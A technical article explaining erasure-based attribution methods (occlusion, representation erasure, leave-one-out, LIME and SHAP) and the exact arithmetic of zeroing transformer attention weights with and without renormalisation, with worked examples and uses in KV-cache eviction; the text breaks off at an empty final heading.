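# Erasure-based attribution in transformers: measuring importance by zeroing attention weights

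## How removal measures importance, and what attention computes

Erasure methods estimate how much a part of a neural network's input or internal computation matters to the network's output by removing that part, running the network again and measuring the change. For example, a classifier might give the label "positive" a probability of 0.91 for the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". If deleting "superb" lowers that probability to 0.38, the word's erasure score is the difference, 0.53.

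Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pass information between words through attention, which takes weighted averages. Researchers have applied the same removal method to this step. They leave the text unchanged, set one word's weight to zero in an attention layer, and observe how the later computation changes.

Write x for the input, f for the model and c for the component under test, which may be a word, a hidden unit or an attention weight. Then

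importance of c = m(f(x)) − m(f(x without c))

where m picks a number out of the output, here the probability of "positive". A positive score means that c raised that number; a negative one means that the number went up once c was gone. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 published explanation methods under this one scheme. They also pointed out that the reasoning is John Stuart Mill's method of difference: find two cases that agree in every circumstance but one, and credit the difference in outcome to that one. An experimenter with a neural network can build the second case at will. Whether it really differs from the original in only one respect is another matter, and most of the trouble with erasure starts there.

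When the component is part of the input, the method is called occlusion. In the usual version for text, described by Bastings and Filippova (2020) in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, one word's input vector is set to zero and the new output is subtracted from the original. This is repeated for every word, so a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, including one with the text intact.

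### Three choices behind every score

An experimenter has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place and what to measure.

An erasure score measures the importance of whatever was removed, which can be a single word, such as "superb", or a whole clause, such as "the acting is superb". A clause's score need not equal the sum of the scores of its words.

Removing a component also means putting another value in its place, because a network computes on numbers and no number means "nothing here". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list the common replacements for an internal value: zero, the average over many inputs, the value from some other input, or the value that results from adding random noise to the input. A small function from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, shows how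 much the importance score can depend on the replacement. Let f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1, so that the output is 1. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output to 0, which gives x₁ a score of 1. Replacing x₁ with 1 leaves the output unchanged, so its score is 0 even though the function and the input are the same.

The probability of one label is the most obvious quantity to measure, but the alternatives below can rank the same components differently. Covert and colleagues also treat how to summarize the effects of removal as a choice. Most work on attention removes one component, or one fixed group, at a time. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, instead averages a component's effect over all the combinations of other components that could be present. Computing it exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n components, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible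 for more than about twenty.

### Measuring the change

In the table, p is the model's probability distribution over outputs with the component in place, and q is the distribution without it. The vectors u and v are one token's internal vector before and after the removal.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | p(y) − q(y), for one output y | Where the lost probability went |
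| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all y | Direction: help and harm to the favoured output both count as positive |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p, r) + ½ KL(q, r), with r = (p + q) / 2 | Direction again; a ceiling of log 2 squeezes large changes together |
| Decision flip | 1 if p and q have different top-ranked outputs, otherwise 0 | Every change that leaves the winner in place |
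| Cosine distance | 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) | Changes in length, and whether any later layer uses the difference |

For the film review, with "negative" as the only other label, the drop is 0.53 and the decision flips. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.62 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.17, out of a maximum of 0.69. The KL divergence depends on the order of p and q, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to an output that p allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems. Checking whether the decision flips is easy to understand but crude, because it detects a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses one from 0.99 to 0.51.

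A classifier computes raw scores, called logits, and then converts them into probabilities. The same change in logits also moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. With two labels, reducing the gap between the logits from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, while reducing the gap from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Some researchers therefore subtract logits instead of probabilities.

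Researchers often use erasure to test a whole ranking of words produced by another explanation method. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the evidence for each answer, uses two measures for this. Let r be the words an explanation picks out as important, and m the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without r)

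sufficiency = m(full text) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the chosen words are removed. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means the model is nearly as confident with only the chosen words as with the full text. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the chosen words made the model more confident. If a review contains both "superb" and "unforgettable", an explanation that picks only "superb" may do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, since "unforgettable" can be enough to sustain the prediction. When an explanation gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues test the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results, so that the outcome does not depend on a single cut-off.

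### What one attention layer computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, with 512 numbers per token.

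The attention step multiplies every token's representation by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle how much each token counts, and the values are what the layer mixes. To update token i, the layer takes the query of i and compares it with the key of every token j:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because long vectors tend to give large products, and these push the next operation into a region where training barely moves. That operation is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

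weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one score changes all of them, so different ways of removing a token from the layer give different results.

Models that generate text one token at a time also need causal masking, which prevents each token from drawing on later ones. The layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, and since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Models that only process existing text, such as BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, don't use this mask.

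A layer runs several of these computations side by side. Each one is a head, with matrices of its own and hence its own pattern of weights; the original model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. An output matrix brings the results back to full size, and the layer adds them to the representation that came in. This addition is the residual connection. A feed-forward sublayer follows, a small network that processes each token separately, and the layer adds its output in the same way. In short:

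new representation = old representation + attention output + feed-forward output

The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. The original model stacked six such layers in each of its two halves, and later models stack dozens. After the final layer, a language model converts the last token's representation into a probability for every possible next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still uses this layout as its reference, though current models vary the parts. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores keys and values in compressed form and replaces the single feed-forward network with many "experts", only a few of which process any one token. All of these models still compute a weighted sum of values.

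Because of the residual connection, each layer adds to what it receives, so a token's representation is its original word vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward steps have added so far. After the first attention layer it already contains some information from other tokens, and by the upper layers it contains a good deal. This matters for erasing a token, because "the representation of *Man*" then refers to a position in the text rather than to the content of one word.

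Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) showed this in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took the representation at the last token of a name, converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens as if it were the final output, and examined the top of the list. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2's 48, the list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark", which "Man" alone would be unlikely to produce. Across many names, they measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, whereas even the best of a name's initial word vectors averaged only 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 29 per cent in GPT-J. Feed-forward sublayers supplied most of the added facts. But a feed-forward sublayer processes one position at a time,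 so information from "Iron" could reach the position of "Man" only through attention.

### Why an attention weight is not an effect

How much a token adds to the attention output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. The weights alone can therefore mislead as a measure of importance, even though they are positive, sum to 1, and are available without removing anything. For example, a token with weight 0.67 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.067 to the output, while a token with weight 0.09 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.45, almost seven times as long. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight.

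That correction covers only one layer. Bastings and Filippova object that an attention weight reflects a single point in the computation and applies to representations that may already have mixed in other inputs. For example, a large weight on "Man" may in effect be a large weight on "Iron" if the representation of "Man" already includes information from "Iron". The weight also doesn't show whether later layers use the weighted sum, ignore it or cancel it. Erasure experiments helped start a long dispute over whether attention weights can nevertheless serve as explanations.

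Gradients are the other common shortcut. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the input, while erasure measures the full effect of removing a component. The two differ where the output has levelled off. At a probability of 0.998, the gradient is close to zero, yet deleting the decisive word could still change the prediction. Gradients need much less computation, though, since one forward and one backward pass cover all the words.

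### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, giving the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the model's explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning the model never followed, which may be worse than having no explanation.

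They also argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Even a gain in users' performance is little evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

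Erasure tests an explanation without human judgment by removing whatever the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. The test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse.

On the film reviews in ERASER, attention matched human judgments of evidence better than LIME did but scored lower on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each review by the attention weights of a classifier (a single attention layer on top of BERT and a recurrent network) and again by LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention scored 0.417 for agreement with the passages people had marked as evidence, against 0.280 for LIME, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For comprehensiveness, attention scored 0.129, LIME 0.187 and a random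 ranking 0.058. Attention and LIME were nearly level on sufficiency. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the comprehensiveness scores were 0.037 for attention, 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for a random ranking. Some of LIME's lead is probably built in, because LIME derives its scores from perturbed inputs and comprehensiveness is also measured on perturbed inputs. That advantage does not explain attention's low score on FEVER, where deleting the words it ranked highest had about as little effect as deleting words at random.

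## Occluding inputs and erasing hidden units

### A grey square over an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to find out whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its usual surroundings. They had trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes. The test has five steps:

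1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover one part of the image with a grey square and run the classifier again.
3. Record the new probability at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
5. Colour each position by its probability. In the resulting heat map, the lowest values mark the areas that the classifier most depends on.

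Each position requires one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. If the image is W pixels on each side, the square k pixels and the step s pixels, there are ((W − k)/s + 1)² positions, and the intact image adds one more pass. *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023) gives a small example in which a 4-by-4 patch moves 4 pixels at a time over a 28-by-28 image. This produces a 7-by-7 map and takes 50 passes. Moving the same patch one pixel at a time would take 626.

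In one photograph, of a Pomeranian with a ball, "pomeranian" remained the most probable label for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of one feature map (the outputs of a single filter across the image) in the network's fifth layer, choosing the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to the lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so the strongest internal response did not show which part of the image mattered most to the classification.

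In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus measured how occlusion changed the network's internal vectors. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of each face, and compared the changes across dogs, counting only whether each number went up or down. In layer 5, the changes disagreed less when eyes or noses were hidden (0.067 to 0.079) than when random patches were (0.107), which suggests that the layer represented these parts in a similar way across dogs. In layer 7, the scores were almost the same, at about 0.069 for eyes and noses and 0.073 for random patches.

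A grey square hides part of the image but also adds a new object, which may introduce a feature that the network might respond to. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels to reduce this risk.

### Erasing dimensions, hidden units and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the method to text and extended it beyond the input. They erased words, single numbers ("dimensions") within a word's vector, and hidden units, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Their score uses the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability:

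loss = −log P(correct label)

importance of c = average over examples of (loss without c − loss with c) / (loss with c)

Their printed equation reverses the two terms of the numerator, but the scores in their tables follow the order given here. A score of 1 means that the erasure doubled the loss. The score has no upper limit, and its minimum is −1, which occurs when the erasure makes the model certain of the correct label.

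Because the change is relative, the score depends heavily on how confident the model was initially. In the film review from the previous section, deleting "superb" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.38. If "positive" is the correct label, the loss rises from 0.094 to 0.968 and the score is 9.3. A fall from 0.60 to 0.25 shrinks the probability by about the same factor, but the score is only 1.7.

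To test individual dimensions, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks about single words, such as tagging parts of speech and predicting how common a word is. The inputs were ready-made word vectors of 50 numbers, and each erasure set one number to zero. With GloVe, a widely used set of such vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 dominated instead. Importance spread across many dimensions only after they removed both. Part-of-speech accuracy barely changed, going from 0.912 to 0.915 after the first removal and 0.914 after the second. Both dimensions correlate with word frequency (R² of 0.55 and 0.27), and the error in predicting frequency rose from 0.349 to 0.413.

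So a high score shows that one trained network depends on a component, but not that the task requires it, since the retrained networks got most of what they needed elsewhere.

Importance became lower and more even across units in higher hidden layers, which Li and colleagues take to mean that the final decision is robust to changes in any one unit. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it cannot depend on only a few of them, also made importance more even across the input dimensions.

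To study whole words, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labelled from very negative to very positive. They compared three recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and are an older design than transformers. A plain recurrent network reached an accuracy of 0.453 on the five labels. An LSTM, which has learned gates that control what it keeps in memory, reached 0.501, and a two-directional LSTM, which also reads the sentence backwards, reached 0.526.

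| Erased word | Plain network | LSTM | Two-directional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| greatest | 0.74 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| hated | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| love | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gates make LSTMs better at focusing on words that carry sentiment. That is plausible, but differences in confidence could account for part of the gap. On a single sentence, a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score of 104, so a network that starts out nearly certain will tend to produce very large scores.

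### Words whose removal helps

Some scores were negative, meaning that the model gave the correct label a higher probability when the word was erased. Li and colleagues ranked these cases for error analysis, to see what confuses a classifier. For the bidirectional LSTM, the lowest score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. Erasing the word removed 90 per cent of the loss, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79.

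They found four patterns in the failures:

- A sentiment word describes the film's content and carries no verdict. "Shame" scored −0.84 in a positive review of a film that "evokes shame" in its characters.
- Context reverses a word's usual sense, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" (−0.82 for "bonehead").
- The word belongs to an unfulfilled expectation or an ironic remark, as in "i should be enjoying this" (−0.81 for "enjoying").
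- The sentence concedes a point that its verdict outweighs, as in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" (−0.72 for "pleasing"). The sentence with "revelatory" is of this kind too.

This kind of error analysis requires the correct label. If Li and colleagues had tracked the model's predicted label instead, "revelatory" would probably have had a positive score, because the word supported the model's mistake.

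### The smallest set of words that flips the decision

Words can also matter jointly, as a phrase or as scattered pieces of evidence. Li and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest set of words, D, whose removal changes the predicted label. They worked with hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which average 120 words, and trying every subset of 120 words would take about 10³⁶ runs. Instead they trained a second network to choose the words. It goes through the review and decides whether to keep or remove each word, after which the original classifier, which stays fixed, labels what is left. The second network learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a reward:

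reward = (1/|D| if the label changes, otherwise 0) − γ × (number of switches between keeping and removing within sentences)

Flipping the label by removing two words gives a reward of 0.5 before the penalty, and flipping it by removing ten gives 0.1. The penalty, weighted by γ, favours removing whole phrases.

Guests had rated each hotel's value, rooms, service and location separately, from 1 to 5, and the classifiers predicted one of these ratings at a time. In the published examples, the search picks out phrases about the aspect being rated. It removed fewer words to change the prediction of a memory network, a design with attention over words and sentences, than to change that of a bidirectional LSTM, for which it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that the memory network is easier to interpret. The evidence is thin, because they show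 four reviews and give no average counts. The LSTM also predicted the right rating for only 30 to 51 per cent of reviews, depending on the aspect, which further weakens the comparison. The search is also approximate, so a smaller set of words than the one it finds may be enough to flip the label.

Later work on machine translation supports searching over sets of words. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) compared erasure scores for single words with a gradient-based ranking on Chinese-to-English translation. Erasure was better at finding the one word whose removal did the most damage, but the gradient-based ranking was better at choosing two or more words to remove.

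### Four ways to remove a word

Descriptions of the removal step can be vague, because removing a word can mean different operations. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, say that Li and colleagues replace the word with zero, whereas Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, says that they delete it. The table shows the main options for removing "good" from "good film, but very glum," a review that Harbecke uses.

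| Removal | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "film, but very glum." | Every later word moves up one position |
| Special token | A mask or unknown-word token, then the rest | The token may have a meaning of its own to the model, or none |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros, then the rest | The position stays, but no real word has this vector |
| Averaging over substitutes | "nice film, …", "great film, …" and so on, one at a time | Many runs, and the result depends on a second model |

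A mask token can stand for "no information" only if the model has learned to treat it that way. BERT learns to fill in masked words during pretraining, but Kim and colleagues object that the token never appears when a classifier is fine-tuned. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models that generate text from left to right have no trained equivalent, and zero vectors and padding tokens are out of distribution for them.

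Averaging avoids placeholders. A language model estimates how likely each word w is in the gap, and those likelihoods weight the classifier's outputs:

f(x without word i) ≈ Σ p(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i)

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip very unlikely candidates, while Harbecke draws 100 samples for each word.

Harbecke's classifier correctly gives the review a probability of 0.98 of being positive. When he deletes "good", or replaces it with the unknown-word token, the probability falls almost to zero, so the word's score is 0.98. The other words receive almost nothing. Averaging over the substitutes that came up at least twice instead gives scores of about 0.24 for "good", 0.57 for "film" and 0.50 for "glum". "Good" loses most of its score because BERT often produced the same word again (34 times in 100) or another word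 of praise. Even "glum" gets a positive score, because it is compared with its substitutes, and the most common one, "bad", lowers the probability to 0.003.

Deletion tests whether the rest of the sentence is enough for a positive label, while averaging measures how much a word adds to what its context already suggests.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue against deletion by imagining a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It would label "It's a masterpiece." positive and "It's a ." negative. Deletion would then make nearly every word in a positive sentence look important and no word in a negative one, whatever the words meant. Kim and colleagues show a milder case with a real classifier. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers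 the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" leaves it at 0.977. Padding therefore gives the comma a score of 0.089, which is too high for a comma.

Averaging has a weakness too. If the context fully determines a word, the language model puts the same word back every time, so the word scores zero however much the classifier depends on it. Harbecke accepts this, arguing that such a word adds no information, but it is a defect for anyone who wants to know which words the classifier uses. Across the film reviews that Harbecke and Alt tested, scores from deletion and from averaging had a mean correlation of only 0.52, so the choice of method affects more than a few odd sentences.

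### Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP in one scheme

The framework of Covert and colleagues describes each explanation method by three choices: how it removes features (words, pixels or other inputs), what model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results. D is the full set of features, and u(S) is the model's behaviour when only the features in a subset S are present. The first two choices define u, and the third determines how its values become one score per feature.

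| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (occlusion) | Zeros, a grey patch or deletion | Output for one input | u(D) − u(D without i) |
| LIME, for images | Default values, such as grey pixels | Output for one input | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
| SHAP | Averaging over other values | Output for one input | Shapley value |
| LOCO | Retraining without the feature | Loss over a dataset | u(D) − u(D without i) |

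LOCO ("leave one covariate out") can be described in the same terms as occlusion, but it measures a feature's importance by retraining the model without it. Under LOCO, dimension 31 of the GloVe vectors would score close to zero on part-of-speech tagging, since a network retrained without it did just as well.

The simple model that LIME fits has one number per feature, bᵢ, and the numbers of the features present should add up to roughly the classifier's output. LIME therefore minimises

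Σ π(S) × (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S))² + penalty

where the outer sum runs over the groups S of features left in place, the inner sum over the features in S, and the weights π(S) set how much each group counts. The penalty usually pushes small coefficients to zero, to keep the explanation short.

SHAP gives feature i its Shapley value, here for d features:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

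The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of size |S|. Each group size therefore has the same total weight.

The phrase "not bad" shows how the summaries differ. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the whole phrase, 0.3 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 when both words are missing. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and "bad" a score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. These scores add up to 1.2, although the phrase raised the probability by only 0.3, because each score includes the full effect of combining the words. The Shapley values average over both orders in which the words could be added, giving 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", which add up to 0.3. LIME gives the same two numbers here if all four versions have equal weight and there is no regularization penalty, but with more words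 the two methods generally differ. How a method handles combinations also matters when two features carry the same information.

Fitting LIME exactly requires all 2ᵈ groups, as does computing the exact Shapley value, so in practice both LIME and SHAP use a sample of them.

Covert and colleagues also count a feature as truly removed only if the result does not depend on the value it had. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible. They also argue that the only form of removal consistent with the rules of probability is averaging over the values that are likely given the remaining features. Both Kim and colleagues and Harbecke approximate this for text, using BERT to estimate the likelihoods. The argument is a good reason to average when the aim is to measure information, but it is weaker when the aim is to trace the computation that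 a particular network performs.

### Why erase inside the network

Leave-one-out remains in use partly because it needs no access to a model's internals. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) applies the same word-deletion score to BERT and to more recent models such as Qwen and Llama, using only repeated calls for predictions. The number of runs becomes a problem on long prompts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that all the leave-one-out values can be estimated with a number of runs that depends on the desired accuracy, not the prompt's length, provided that the model's output varies smoothly enough as tokens fade out. They fade tokens by gradually masking attention scores, leaving the text unchanged.

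What the score can show depends on where in the network the experimenter makes the removal. Deleting a word from the input changes every later computation at once. In a causal model with 32 layers, deleting the third of ten tokens can alter the vectors of the seven tokens after it at every layer, 224 vectors in all, and it also shifts those tokens by one position. In a model without causal masking, such as BERT, the earlier tokens can change as well. The drop in probability combines all these effects, so it cannot show at which layer the word mattered, or whether its information reached the final token directly or through a neighbouring token.

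Erasing attention weights in one layer does not change the input or any earlier layer. If an experimenter sets the final token's attention weight on "superb" to zero in every head of layer 20, the sentence stays grammatical and no token changes position. The first difference appears in the final token's vector at layer 20, and all later differences follow from it. The resulting score captures much less than the word's full influence, because layer 5 may have copied information from "superb" into the vector for "acting", and that information is still available to the final token.

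Removing a token from the input hides it from every layer, but blocking attention to it may not. *Jevidence* (2026), a study of which parts of a document sway a model's choice between options, gives the example of Qwen models, where some layers use linear attention and so have no attention weights to block. A token hidden only from the ordinary attention layers would still influence the output.

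## The arithmetic of removing a token from an attention layer

Setting the final token's attention weight on "superb" to zero leaves the other weights in that head summing to less than 1. An experimenter can leave them that way or scale them up to sum to 1, and this choice can move a token from the bottom of the importance ranking to the top. Other edits hide a token without changing its weight. Because a head's output is a weighted sum, the effect of each edit on that output has an exact formula.

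Take one head and one query. Let aₖ be the attention weight on token k and vₖ that token's value vector, so that the head's output is

z = Σ aₖvₖ

and let j be the token to remove.

### Zeroing the weight, with and without renormalisation

If aⱼ becomes zero and the other weights stay as they were, the sum loses one term:

change in z = −aⱼvⱼ

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposes the length of this change as a measure of importance, though it computes the length after applying the head's output matrix. The measure therefore gives the effect of this erasure without a second run of the model. A token whose value vector is close to zero scores almost zero, even with an attention weight of 0.8.

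Renormalisation divides each remaining weight by 1 − aⱼ, so that the weights sum to 1 again. The new output is (z − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ). Subtracting the old output z and putting both terms over the same denominator gives

change in z = [aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)] × (z − vⱼ)

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *CAOTE* and use it to save memory. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and on long texts this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. Goel and colleagues discard the tokens whose removal would change the attention output least. Adding the formula to H2O, a method that ranks tokens by the attention they receive, raised its accuracy on a set of long-text tasks by more than 30 per cent.

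Under renormalisation, a long value vector no longer makes a token important by itself. As *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out, the token needs a non-negligible weight and a value that differs from the current output. If every token in a passage had the same value vector, removing one and renormalising would leave the output unchanged, whereas removing it without renormalising would shrink the output by the fraction aⱼ.

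The formula has a second form that is easier to interpret. Write "rest" for the weighted average of the other tokens' values, which is also the output after renormalisation. Then

change in z = aⱼ × (rest − vⱼ)

Zeroing token j's attention weight and renormalising the others gives the same output as keeping all the weights and replacing the value vector vⱼ with the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their attention. Without renormalisation, zeroing the weight is equivalent to replacing vⱼ with the zero vector.

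### A worked example

If three tokens have weights 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and values (0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4), the output is z = (0.38, 0.2).

| Removed token | Output without renormalisation | Length of change | Output with renormalisation | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.08 | (1.50, 1.00) | 1.38 |
| Second | (0.08, 0.20) | 0.30 | (0.09, 0.24) | 0.29 |
| Third | (0.38, 0) | 0.20 | (0.40, 0) | 0.20 |

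Renormalisation moves the first token from last place to first in the ranking. The token adds almost nothing to the output, but it holds 80 per cent of the weight, so removing it and renormalising makes the other two weights five times as large. The scores of the other two tokens barely change, because their weights are small and the correction factor 1 / (1 − aⱼ) is close to 1.

Tokens like the first one are common in language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens that take a very large share of the attention and carry little content "attention sinks". *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) also uses the renormalised formula, to decide which tokens to keep in memory. It needs no special rule to protect sinks, because their large weight tends to push them up the ranking. An eviction method that ranked tokens by the length of aⱼvⱼ would put the first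 token in the example last and discard it.

The right ranking depends on what "without the token" should mean. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, renormalise so that the output does not shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. In the example, however, renormalising after the first removal increases the output's length from 0.43 to 1.80. The result is still a weighted average of value vectors, like every softmax output, but the model may seldom produce one like it. The score of 1.38 reflects how much the first token reduced the weights of the others, while 0.08 reflects how much it contributed to the output.

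The score without renormalisation also changes if the same vector is added to every token's value, as BERT does with a learned bias. Adding a bias of (10, 0) in the example would make the output (10.38, 0.2). The changes without renormalisation would then have lengths 8.08, 1.80 and 0.54, so the first token would now rank highest, as it does with renormalisation. The lengths with renormalisation would remain 1.38, 0.29 and 0.20, because a vector shared by all the values cancels out of z − vⱼ.

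In each row of the table, the two outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length, by the factor 1 / (1 − aⱼ). The cosine distance would therefore give both operations the same score if it were applied to a single head's output. The scores differ once the layer combines several heads, each with its own factor, and adds the result to the old representation.

The output matrix, applied before that addition, can alter the ranking of the tokens again, so Go and Park multiply the change by this matrix before taking its length. If the matrix discarded the first coordinate in the example, the scores without renormalisation would be 0, 0 and 0.20, and the second token would no longer rank first. With renormalisation, the scores would be 0.80, 0.04 and 0.20.

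Some eviction methods simplify the formula to save computation. *LongFlow* (2026) approximates the renormalised change with aⱼvⱼ and bounds the error. The error is exactly aⱼ × rest, which has length 0.02 for the third token and 1.44 for the first, so the approximation is accurate only for tokens with small weights. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) contrasts such scores with a version that keeps the distance between value and output and drops only the factor 1 / (1 − aⱼ). In the example, this version gives 0.28, 0.24 and 0.19. The tokens rank in the same order as under the full formula, but the first token's lead over the second shrinks to 0.04.

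### Removing several tokens at once

For a set of tokens with total weight A, the renormalised change is

change in z = Σ aⱼ(z − vⱼ) / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the removed tokens. *DropKV* (2026) treats the removal of a set as the general case and obtains the single-token formula from it.

Without renormalisation, the changes add up, so removing the first two tokens of the example changes the output by (−0.38, 0), the sum of the two separate changes. This no longer holds with renormalisation. Removing both tokens leaves the third with all the weight, and the output becomes (0, 4), a change of length 3.82, though the separate changes had lengths of only 1.38 and 0.29. Scores for single tokens therefore poorly predict the effect of removing a group, even within one head and before any later layer processes the output.

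Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, need the formula for sets because they study models that describe images, and they block a head's attention to many image tokens at once. They want to know how much this would lower the logit of the word the model is about to produce, as estimated at that layer. Running the model again for every head and every word would take too long, since LLaVA-1.5, one of their models, has 1,024 heads. They use gradients instead:

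drop in logit ≈ Σ aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) / (1 − A)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight on token j, and ḡ is the weighted average of these gradients over all tokens. The estimate has the same form as the exact formula, but replaces each value vector with its estimated effect on one word. Like any gradient-based estimate, it can be wrong for a change as large as blocking a whole image.

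The formula breaks down when the set includes every token, because 1 − A is then zero and there is nothing left to average. Serrano and Smith encounter this case when they remove items one by one until the model's decision changes. They substitute a zero vector when they remove the last item, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

### Masked scores and zeroed values

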